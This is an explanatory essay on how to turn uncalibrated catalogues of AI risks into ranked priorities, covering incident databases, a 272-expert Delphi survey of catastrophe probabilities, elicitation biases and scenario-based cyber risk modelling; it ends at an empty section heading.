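# Turning unranked AI risk lists into calibrated priorities

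## What is an AI risk list, and why does it not say what to do first?

An AI risk list is a catalogue of possible harms from artificial intelligence that gives no estimate of how likely or how large each harm is. Academics, standards bodies, governments and AI companies have written dozens of them, nearly all since 2020. The entries range from chatbots that give false information to AI systems that help someone build a weapon. A regulator or safety team cannot work on every entry at once, and the list gives no reason to start with one rather than another.

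Setting priorities requires adding the missing estimates. Many of the harms have never happened, so the estimates must come at least partly from expert judgement, and some experts judge better than others. Researchers in other fields have dealt with this by asking experts for probabilities, testing the same experts on questions with known answers, and giving more weight to those who score well. No published exercise seems to have done all of this for a broad AI risk list, so the case for trying it relies on a fair amount of inference from results in other fields and from narrower work about AI.

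### What the lists contain

The AI Risk Repository, maintained by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is a list compiled from other lists. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe how they built it. In April 2024 they searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks. These searches, together with citation searches and expert suggestions, produced 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these, using software that learned from their decisions, and stopped under a preset rule when further screening was unlikely to find more relevant documents. They then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts kept recommending documents until December 2025, and 31 of those also qualified, bringing the total to 74.

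From these documents the group copied out the risk categories and subcategories, word for word where they could. An entry can be as broad as "privacy risks" or as narrow as the leaking of sensitive information by a model, and each counts as one of the 1,725 risks in the database. To sort them, the group started from an existing classification, tried to fit the entries into it, and changed it wherever they did not fit. The result has seven domains:

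- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

The domains are divided into 24 subdomains, such as "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". Only 1,506 of the entries fit this scheme; the others lacked detail or did not describe a risk. A separate scheme sorts entries by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether they do so on purpose, and whether it happens before or after deployment.

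The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 risks from 43 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), which announced the fourth version in December 2025. The count of 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks was still the one in use in November 2026, when Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) cited it in *Whose Risks Count?*, a study of company disclosures. (The project's home page has given the number of frameworks as 65, which is the figure for the version before.)

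Other lists are much shorter. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a risk profile for generative AI in 2024 with twelve entries in alphabetical order, including confabulation, data privacy and information security. NIST defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences (reprinted in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*), but the profile gives neither number for its twelve entries. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, in a framework that the MIT group added in 2025, use four types: misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic risk. A list of much the same risks can therefore have four entries or 1,725, depending on how finely it divides them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the 1,725 overlap.

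Slattery and colleagues say they "could not capture risk likelihood, severity, or interactions between risks", and they ask for later work to do so. In the meantime, a reader in a hurry may be tempted to rank the risks using numbers that already exist.

### Counting documents

One such number is how many documents mention a risk. In the preprint edition of their work, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) worked this out for the 65 documents they had by April 2025. Some of the subdomains:

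| Subdomain | Share of documents that mention it | Share of all entries |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 5% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 33% | 8% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 25% | 4% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 21% | 1% |
| Multi-agent risks | 5% | 3% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | under 1% |

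These counts measure attention, and they can rank risks differently. Toxic content has more entries than discrimination but appears in about half as many documents. The counts also depend on how the group chose documents. It left out any document about a single kind of risk, so a large specialist literature on one danger adds nothing to that danger's count. When the included documents name a type of AI, it is most often large language models or generative AI, and risks from many AI systems interacting would naturally come up less in those documents. The documents also aren't independent, since people who write a new classification have usually read the old ones.

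Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics rank fairly low in the table, yet they tied for the highest mean severity when Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts could be wrong, but attention and judged severity evidently differ, and a count of documents measures only attention.

### Counting incidents

Incident databases look more promising because they record things that have happened. The two best known are the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit news reports and other documents, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects news articles automatically and is run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. By mid-2026 the first held 1,460 incidents and the second 9,218, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha,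 Owen and colleagues, 2026).

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a case must pass to enter such a database. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise AI as the cause, and a record has to exist and survive. The record then has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition. If each filter passed half the cases that reached it (an invented figure), one case in 64 would get in. The filters also favour some kinds of case over others. A chatbot that shocks an American user and goes viral will very probably get in, while a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably will not.

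The limited evidence on reporting rates suggests that they are low. Mengesha and colleagues cite US survey research from 2005 to 2017 in which only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to company filings and found that the companies providing or deploying the systems had themselves reported fewer than 2% of those incidents. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) warn in *From Incidents to Insights* that the AI Incident Database's reports come almost exclusively from English-language media, and that incident data generally reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur.

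Mengesha and colleagues illustrate the size of the gap by asking how often chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when US users seek support. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025, while their own estimate, extrapolated from figures OpenAI published about ChatGPT, was about 4 million conversations. That estimate is rough, and several of its assumptions could be well off, but no plausible correction brings it near 12. Incident counts can also be too high. The OECD monitor had 77 matches for the same year, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general trend stories. Entries in the AI Incident Database are also only *alleged* harms or near harms, and Atherton and McGregor (2026) state in their *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that it does not independently adjudicate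 every factual claim.

Even if every incident were reported, a count would still mix how dangerous a system is with how much people use it. Self-driving cars are a useful example because US law requires companies to report their crashes. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, which would suggest that the cars were getting more dangerous. But Mengesha and colleagues estimate that miles driven more than tripled over the same period, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, by Abraham, Chen and colleagues, tested whether the AI Incident Database alone could reveal which phase the self-driving problem was in, and compared the answers with California's mandatory reports. Agreement was 0.062 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

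Harms that build up slowly hardly appear in incident databases. Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, note that the databases they used define an incident as a single event, so a gradual loss of livelihoods or a growing emotional dependence on chatbots has no natural entry. The two shortcuts therefore contradict each other on socioeconomic and environmental harm. More documents discuss this domain than any other (76%), but it had no more than three incidents in any year in an edition of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* that covered 2015 to 2025.

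Counting past incidents also does little to help rank harms that have not happened, such as an AI-assisted pandemic. Ten years without one would be 90% likely if the annual chance were 1%, and 99.9% likely if it were 0.01%. Ten such years are therefore weak evidence about which figure is closer to the truth, even though one risk is a hundred times the other.

Good incident records still provide a rough lower bound on some harms, and mandatory ones, like the crash reports, also provide facts for testing forecasters' accuracy.

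### What a priority estimate needs

No one can assign a probability to an entry such as "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" until someone defines its harm and time period. The harm could be money lost by US residents to investment fraud that uses AI-generated media. The period matters because almost any harm becomes likely over a long enough time. Mengesha and colleagues offer a useful template, "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subjects at risk, O is their opportunity to come to harm, R is the harmful event, and T is the timeframe.

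A single probability is also not enough. There will be AI fraud, but what matters is whether the losses come to one billion dollars or 100 billion, so the estimate has to be a probability distribution over sizes of harm. Lastly, comparing fraud with, for instance, deaths from AI-assisted weapons requires a rule for weighing one kind of harm against another, and any such rule contains a value judgement. The scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts sets the threshold for catastrophe at one million deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage. Taken literally, this equates one death with 100,000 dollars of damage, though they caution that the benchmarks at each level might not be equivalent.

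### The basic vocabulary

Experts usually express a distribution through a few **quantiles**. A quantile is a value that the true answer falls below with a stated probability. If an expert gives $1 billion, $3 billion and $12 billion as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for a loss, they think there is a 5% chance that the loss is under $1 billion, a 50% chance that it is under $3 billion, and a 5% chance that it exceeds $12 billion.

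**Calibration** is how closely stated probabilities match how often things turn out true. The range from an expert's 5% quantile to their 95% quantile should contain the truth nine times in ten. If an expert gives twenty such ranges and only eleven contain the truth, the expert is overconfident. A single range is weak evidence of this. Skill also requires ranges narrow enough to be useful, since someone who always answers "between zero and a trillion" will rarely be wrong but gives no useful information.

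A **target question** is one whose answer is needed to set priorities but isn't known when the experts reply, such as how much US residents will lose to AI-enabled investment fraud from 2027 to 2031, including unreported losses. Organisers check the experts' calibration with **seed questions**, which come from the same field but whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. For example, the FBI's complaint centre reports each April on the previous year, and for 2025 it counted 632 million dollars of losses in investment-fraud complaints that mentioned AI. In December 2026, organisers could ask experts what that figure will be for 2026.

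The organisers must then combine the answers. Suppose three experts put the chance of some disaster within five years at 1%, 4% and 10%. **Equal weighting** takes the simple average, which is 5%. **Performance weighting** bases each expert's weight on their score on seed questions. If those scores led to weights of 70%, 20% and 10% respectively, the result would be 2.5%. There are several competing methods for turning scores into weights.

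Both of these results are examples of a **linear pool**, a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging distributions instead of best guesses matters when experts disagree. If one expert is nearly sure that a loss will be about 1 billion dollars and another that it will be about 9 billion, an equally weighted pool puts half the probability near 1 billion and half near 9 billion. Averaging their best guesses would give 5 billion, which neither expert believes.

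**Expected harm** summarizes a distribution as one number, the sum of each possible amount of harm multiplied by its probability over the stated period. A rare risk with a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people within five years, and otherwise no effect, has an expected harm of 1,000 deaths. A common risk with a 90% chance of 500 deaths and a 10% chance of 2,000 has an expected harm of 650 deaths, so the rare risk ranks higher. But if the true chance of the rare disaster is 0.5%, its expected harm drops to 500 deaths and the order reverses. A ranking by expected harm can therefore depend on the difference between a 1% and a 0.5% chance, which few people can judge by intuition.

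## What did the largest expert ranking of AI risks find?

The largest attempt so far to add estimates to an AI risk list is the June 2026 survey by Saeri and colleagues. They asked 272 experts how much harm each of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains would cause by 2030. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. How far readers can rely on those figures depends largely on what the experts understood by "catastrophe" and on whether anyone checked their judgement.

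### How the study worked

The researchers used the Delphi method, which collects expert judgement over several anonymous rounds. Each expert first answers alone, usually with written reasons. The organisers then show everyone the group's answers and reasons, and each expert can revise their own answers. Anonymity should make experts less likely to defer to the most senior panellist, and reading each other's reasons can clear up disagreements that come only from interpreting a question differently.

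This study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. In the later rounds, the experts saw histograms of the earlier answers, other experts' comments, and AI-written summaries of those comments. The survey form already contained each expert's previous answers, so an expert who changed nothing kept them. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 finished all three rounds.

Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The team could track 826 invitations, which led to 163 completed surveys. Other participants came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. Among those who gave these details, 79% were in North America or Europe, 45% worked at universities and 4% worked at frontier AI companies.

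The experts chose which risks they knew enough about and rated only those, on average about eight of the 24. Environmental harm had the fewest raters (34) and lack of transparency the most (163). For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
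| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

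The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing efforts but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers then averaged the distributions for each risk, giving equal weight to everyone who rated it (a linear pool).

### What the experts answered

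These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual, where 1 is negligible and 5 is catastrophic:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4 | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5 | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6 | 7% |
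| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8 | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1 | 5 to 10% |

The top two categories overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" is about people deliberately using AI to attack others, while "dangerous capabilities" is about what an AI system can do, whether the harm comes from misuse, from the system having the wrong goals, or from an accident. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong in both.

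The order of these five is uncertain, since all their intervals overlap. The intervals show only how much the average might move if the researchers had drawn a different sample of similar experts. They would be just as narrow if the whole panel were wrong in the same direction.

Ranking the risks by chance of catastrophe gives a different order from ranking them by mean severity. False information ranked fifth by mean severity, but AI misalignment (about 17%) and governance failure (about 14%) both had a higher chance of catastrophe. Mean severity is also a poor guide to expected harm, because each level of the scale covers harms roughly a hundred times larger than the one below. A risk that is certain to kill 10,000 people and one with an even chance of killing 50 or 2 million both have a mean severity of 4, but the second has about a hundred times as many expected deaths.

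With pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell for every risk, yet all 24 kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Five stayed above 10%, with three at 12% (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two at 11% (power centralization, and inequality and unemployment). Environmental harm's tie for first is based on only 34 raters. Competitive dynamics dropped by ten percentage points, to 7%, but such a drop may not mean the problem is easy to fix. Saeri and colleagues point out that risks with high starting figures had more room to fall, and that experts may have imagined quite different policies because the scenario description was deliberately brief.

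All the experts were also asked to pick up to three risks that most concerned them, including risks outside their own fields. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so no risk was far ahead of the rest. The concern and severity rankings sometimes differ sharply. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it came 8th by concern but 20th by severity. The researchers suggest that some risks may be more prominent to people who don't specialise in them, or that experts care about things the severity scale doesn't capture. A safety team's choice of ranking would determine whether it treated overreliance as a fairly high priority or put it near the bottom.

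The experts also rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. They considered AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They thought the most exposed industries were information, finance and national security. These ratings could help decide who should act on a risk, but they don't help estimate its size.

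### What counted as a catastrophe

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened by putting the odds at one in five that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do mass harm "that could kill millions". The estimate covers any harm that counted as catastrophic, including more than a million deaths, a loss of 100 billion dollars or a global loss of privacy. Axios gave this fuller definition a few lines later, but its opening is easy to misread as a one-in-five chance of millions of deaths. The experts did not divide their points among these types of harm, so nobody can work out the chance of a million deaths from the 21.5%.

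The financial threshold may account for much of it. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a different scale that equates 100,000 deaths with $220 billion of damage. At that rate, a million deaths would correspond to $2.2 trillion, 22 times the Delphi study's alternative threshold of $100 billion. Which rate is right is partly a value judgement.

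It could be lower still if losses add up over time. The researchers originally set the catastrophic threshold at 10 billion dollars, then raised it after pilot testing because some risks already cause larger losses than that each year. A steady loss of 20 billion dollars a year would reach 100 billion in five years without any single disaster. One expert commented that discrimination by AI systems would be hard to keep below 20 billion dollars a year, even with mitigations. Someone who agreed and added up the losses over several years could reasonably call discrimination a near-certain catastrophe, while someone who pictured a sudden event would give it a far lower probability.

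Raising the threshold also left a gap in the scale. A loss of 50 billion dollars is too large to be "severe" and too small to be "catastrophic", but experts still had to assign it a level. The scale also puts a privacy breach affecting more than a million people at the same level, "severe", as several hundred thousand deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to the thresholds could move a risk across the 10% line.

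### The chance of at least one catastrophe

The chance of a catastrophe of some kind depends partly on whether the 18 risks at 10% or more are independent. If they were, and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance that none of them happened would be 0.9 multiplied by itself 18 times, or about 15%, so the chance of at least one would be about 85%.

But the risks are very unlikely to be independent. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 20% chance of AI development going badly in general. If it does, each risk has a 50% chance of becoming a catastrophe; otherwise, none of them does. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is now only about 20%. Overlapping categories also lower this combined chance, since one AI-assisted pandemic could count under several headings.

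Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophic outcome, and they warn against reading their results as evidence that it is high. They expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated. The press release, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), also says not to combine the figures. The University of Queensland (2026), where several of the researchers work, nevertheless announced that the experts saw "at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI". That is literally true, but the panel's averages imply at least 21.5%, because the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be smaller than the chance of the most likely one. The averages don't imply any useful upper limit.

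### Do other forecasts agree?

Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. This is a loose test, because any estimate above about 2% is within a factor of ten of 20%. They cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters in October 2025 put the chance of an AI malfunction causing at least 1,000 deaths or 200 billion dollars of damage before 2032 at 40%. The question's threshold for deaths is a thousand times lower than the Delphi study's, and its threshold for damage is twice as high. It also covers only malfunctions, which excludes the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

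Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The researchers say the comparison is difficult because the tournaments used a threshold of about 800 million deaths, while their own was 1 million. This is a fair point, since one person could consistently hold both views despite the gap of sixtyfold or more.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* provides a better comparison. In a survey in May and June 2026, experts and superforecasters (generalists chosen for a record of accurate short-range forecasts) estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes 100 billion dollars of damage. The median expert put this at 62% by 2050, and gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031. The median superforecaster said 70%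 by 2050, and gave the same 25% chance for the earlier date if the event happened.

This event should be more likely than the Delphi study's catastrophe because the damage threshold is the same, the death threshold is 20,000 times lower, and the question covers every kind of AI harm. Yet the 16% estimate is lower than the Delphi panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities alone. Intangible harms in the Delphi scale and losses that accumulate without any single event could explain some of the difference.

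The averaging method could explain more of the difference, because the institute reports medians and Saeri and colleagues report means. If 102 of the 120 experts on dangerous capabilities had said 10% and the other 18 had said 90%, the median would be 10% and the mean 22%. The real panel disagreed most about the extremes, so a minority with very high estimates may well have pulled the means up. The rest of the difference could be a real one between the two groups of experts, and we can't tell from the published averages which group is closer to the truth.

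### What the design leaves out

The study had no seed questions, so the researchers couldn't tell which experts were well calibrated and had no basis for giving anyone's answers more weight. The Delphi rounds let experts correct misunderstandings and consider arguments they had missed, but they can't replace seed questions because a panel can still converge on a wrong answer.

The figures may be inflated. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk could well be more worried than other experts, and each rated only their own fields, where concern may be highest. Saeri and colleagues raise both possibilities and cite earlier research in which subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. They chose subject experts anyway because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that generalist forecasters lack. That is a good reason to include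 subject experts, but their judgments still need to be tested.

The answer format may also have inflated the estimates of catastrophe. An expert with no idea who spread the 100 points evenly over the five levels would give catastrophe 20%, which is close to the highest figures in the study, and people who are unsure tend to lean towards even splits. The panel's ratings were clearly more than even splits, which have a mean severity of 3, because the top risks were near 3.5. Still, the results for AI welfare give reason for caution. The scale had no area for harm to AI systems, and several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question, yet the panel's ratings gave this risk, too, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

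In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues state that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies" and that 10% is a reference level for comparing risks, not a special threshold. They are less careful in their conclusions, arguing there and in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under most risk-governance frameworks. One of the frameworks they cite is a US guide to dam safety. An engineer who estimates the chance of a dam failing can draw on records of past failures and inspections of the dam. The 10% for an AI risk is an average of untested opinions about a loosely defined event, so it would need to be calibrated before comparing it with that kind of threshold would mean much.

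The risks could still be large, since untested experts can also be too optimistic. Even if the true chances were a tenth of the panel's estimates, each of the top risks would have about a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, as the study defined it, within five years, which would still be a serious problem. The ranking may also be more reliable than the percentages, because a bias that raised every estimate by a similar amount would not change the order. A bias that affected some fields more than others could change it, though, and that is a real possibility because a different group of experts rated each risk.

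### Criticism and the public data

Published criticism of the study is scarce, perhaps partly because many of the panellists are among its 188 authors. Vasco Grilo raised one objection in a comment on a forum post by Peter Slattery, one of the lead researchers, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026). Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they would hardly change, Grilo suggested, AI might not have increased the risks, and might only be associated with them because people now use it for practically everything. The thread shows no reply to the comment.

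As Grilo's question shows, the survey never defined what it means for AI to cause a harm. Some cyberattacks that use AI in 2029 would have happened without it. At least one panellist noticed this problem and asked whether to rate the total harm or only the difference from a world without AI. The answer could matter a great deal. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, forecasters who attributed more of the total catastrophic risk to AI argued that it was becoming so entangled with everything else that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others rejected that premise and attributed less of the risk to AI.

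Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, which should allow some useful checks. With individual answers, anyone could replace the means with medians to see whether a few very high estimates drive the results. Answers from each round would show how far the experts moved after seeing each other's views. All the experts were asked which of the 24 risks were top concerns, so another useful check is whether specialists in a risk were more likely than other panellists to pick it. If they were, that would suggest letting people rate only their own fields raised the figures, although specialists might just know more.

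The data can't support performance weighting because they include no measure of the experts' performance. The researchers could still add it by sending seed questions to the same panel and matching the scores to the existing answers. Only they could do this, since the public answers are anonymous, and the weights would apply to views from 2025.

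## How must a list be rewritten before its entries can be compared?

Seed questions could help identify the better judges on the survey's panel, but the 24 categories they rated would still be different kinds of thing. Fraud and discrimination are harms. Competition between developers is a cause, which harms nobody directly but can make many harms more likely. Dangerous capabilities are things an AI system can do. Jackson and colleagues argue that capabilities are sources of risk rather than risks, because the harm also depends on who uses the system and how good the victims' defences are.

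One event can therefore belong under several entries. Suppose a company rushes out a model to beat a rival, criminals use the model to write malware, and the malware shuts down a hospital's computers and leaks its patient records. That attack fits four entries: competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and privacy. If it killed 20 people, anyone who added up deaths across the list would get 80. The overlap also distorts rankings, since several entries could rank near the top because of mostly the same attacks.

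### Dividing a list changes the answers

The way a list divides up the possibilities affects the probabilities people give, even when its entries don't overlap. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed this in a 1978 experiment, recounted in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), using a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. College students estimated how many of every 100 failures to start a car came from each cause on the tree. One group saw six main causes plus "all other problems", while another group's tree left out the starting system, the ignition system and mischief.

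The group that saw the full tree gave "other" a share of 7.8%. The students in the second group should have given it 46.8% to account for the missing causes, but they gave it only about twice the full-tree group's share and gave too much to the causes they could see. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience did almost as badly. In a further study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car less likely to fail at all. A risk list that leaves out a danger could well have the same effect on its readers.

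In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) found a more general bias, which they call partition dependence. People's probabilities lean towards an even split over the possibilities the question lists. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving every listed possibility the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias appeared for both separate events and continuous quantities. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but top experts in decision analysis still showed it.

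A recent replication suggests that the bias is real but smaller than early experiments implied. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) reports that Ding and Feldman repeated four studies from 2003 with 603 US participants. Seven effects were in the original direction but smaller, one matched the original, and two were indistinguishable from zero. None of this work involved AI risks, so the size of the bias in a panel of AI experts is unknown.

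A small example shows how it could matter. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a stated probability as a weighted mix of what the person believes about the event and a prior belief that treats the possibilities alike. Suppose an expert's real belief is that some risk has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the even split gets a fifth of the weight:

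| Boxes on the form | Catastrophe's share in an even split | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten levels of harm, one of them catastrophic | 10% | 5.2% |
| Five levels of harm, one of them catastrophic | 20% | 7.2% |
| Four lower levels, plus separate boxes for catastrophic deaths, financial loss and political collapse | 43% | 11.8% |

The expert's answer more than doubles from the first form to the last, even though their belief stays the same. The Delphi survey used the second form. The pull towards 20% was probably strongest for the risks that the raters knew least about, so it could have affected the ranking as well as the percentages.

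Organisers can ask experts for quantiles instead of giving them a set of boxes, so that the experts choose the values themselves. However, the ranges people give are often too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give ranges meant to contain the truth 98% of the time, between 20% and 50% of the true values fall outside. Seed questions can at least detect that error. A simple way to check for partition dependence is to divide the same question differently for each half of a panel and compare the totals.

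### From entries to outcomes

The first step is to remove causes and capabilities from the ranking. Experts can still assess them by how much they change the outcomes. Suppose the chance of a severe cyberattack is 3% if developers race each other and 2% if they don't, and the damage would be 10 billion dollars either way. Racing then adds 100 million dollars of expected damage through that outcome. Summing such differences over all the outcomes would show how much racing matters, and it might deserve more attention than any single harm. Organisers should not add that sum to the expected damage from the harms, which already includes it.

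Each remaining entry needs an outcome that someone could measure, at least in principle. A fair test is whether two people who knew all the facts would agree on the answer. "Serious harm from fraud" fails this test, while "dollars lost by victims" passes. Deaths and dollars should have separate questions, though the survey combined them. All the entries also need to cover the same period and place, because a five-year worldwide figure for one risk can't be compared directly with a one-year US figure for another.

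Overlapping events then need a rule that assigns each one to a single entry. For example, a criminal might break into a company's email and use it to trick an accountant into paying a false invoice, which could count as fraud or a cyberattack. One workable rule is to call an event fraud if someone pays because they believed a lie, and a cyberattack if the intrusion itself causes the damage. The rule is partly arbitrary, but that does little harm if the organisers set it before the experts answer and every expert sees it.

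The vague entry "AI-enabled fraud" could become a more exact version of the investment-fraud question given earlier:

> How much money, in 2026 dollars, will US residents lose from 2027 to 2031 to investment fraud in which the fraudster used AI-generated text, images, audio or video to deceive the victim? The total includes unreported losses.

Experts would answer with 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The question covers only investment fraud, so romance scams, false invoices and other types would need separate questions. The word "used" is also a problem, because if nearly every fraudster soon uses AI to write messages, the answer will approach the total loss from investment fraud even if AI has made little difference. Experts should therefore also estimate, in a companion question, how much of the loss would have happened without AI.

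Nobody will observe the answer to that companion question directly. Jackson and colleagues add that attackers are adopting AI in ways outsiders can't easily see, so data on attacks without AI will become harder to find. Still, asking both questions is better than leaving each expert to guess which one the organisers meant, as happened in the Delphi survey.

"AI-enabled cyberattack" needs a different form if the concern is a rare, severe attack:

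> What is the probability that at least one cyberattack launched from 2027 to 2031, in which the attackers used AI to find a weakness, write malicious code or carry out the intrusion, will cause more than $1 billion of damage in the United States within a year of its launch?

Quantiles alone would not distinguish an expert who puts the chance of such an attack at 3% from one who puts it at 0.01%, because both would have to give zero for the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of the damage. It is better to ask for the probability first, and then for quantiles of the total damage from such attacks if at least one happens. A parallel question could cover attacks that kill more than 50 people. Jackson and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 uses these two thresholds, more than 50 deaths or over one billion dollars of damage, in its definition of catastrophic risk. Smaller attacks would go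 in a separate entry, as would the same companion question about what would have happened without AI.

### Breaking an entry into scenarios

These questions are clear, but still hard to answer in one go. An expert has to combine the number of attackers, their skill, the victims' defences and the cost of a successful attack. Splitting the entry into scenarios lets the expert estimate those parts one at a time. The basic formula multiplies how often someone starts the harmful sequence, the probability that it succeeds, and the harm if it does. For deliberate attacks, the frequency can be split further:

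*Expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year, 4% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 of damage. The expected damage is $40 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by half, the total would rise to about $200 million. People who estimate the total directly can easily miss how fairly modest changes multiply into a large one.

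SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has used this approach for cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes each scenario by its actor, its target and its vector (the type of attack). Its example categories gave 560 combinations. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) reduced the possibilities to nine scenarios. They favoured attacks that have been common, and dropped near-duplicates, unrealistic attacks and attacks where they expected AI to make a negligible difference. The nine range from amateurs sending phishing messages to the most capable states conducting espionage. The phishing scenario includes tricking businesses into making payments, so it covers some of what the rule above would call fraud.

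The team then divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 types of attacker tactic, such as gaining initial access or stealing data. An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, so its probability is the product of the steps' probabilities, each estimated assuming the previous step worked. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting in, then a 40% chance of reaching the important files, then a 20% chance of encrypting them, the attack has a 4% chance of success.

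Double counting can occur within a scenario as well as between list entries. For example, an attacker who evades antivirus software is more likely to run malicious code. If experts already accounted for evasion when estimating the probability that the code runs, a separate evasion step would count the same obstacle twice. For this reason, the SaferAI team sometimes left out the evasion step or set its probability to 100%.

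The scenarios also address what AI contributes. The team first used past data and expert review to estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get little or no help from AI. To test the review process, they gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of them deliberately falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one person in a field with relatively good data. The team then had to estimate how each factor would change with AI of different abilities.

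### What the experts found hard

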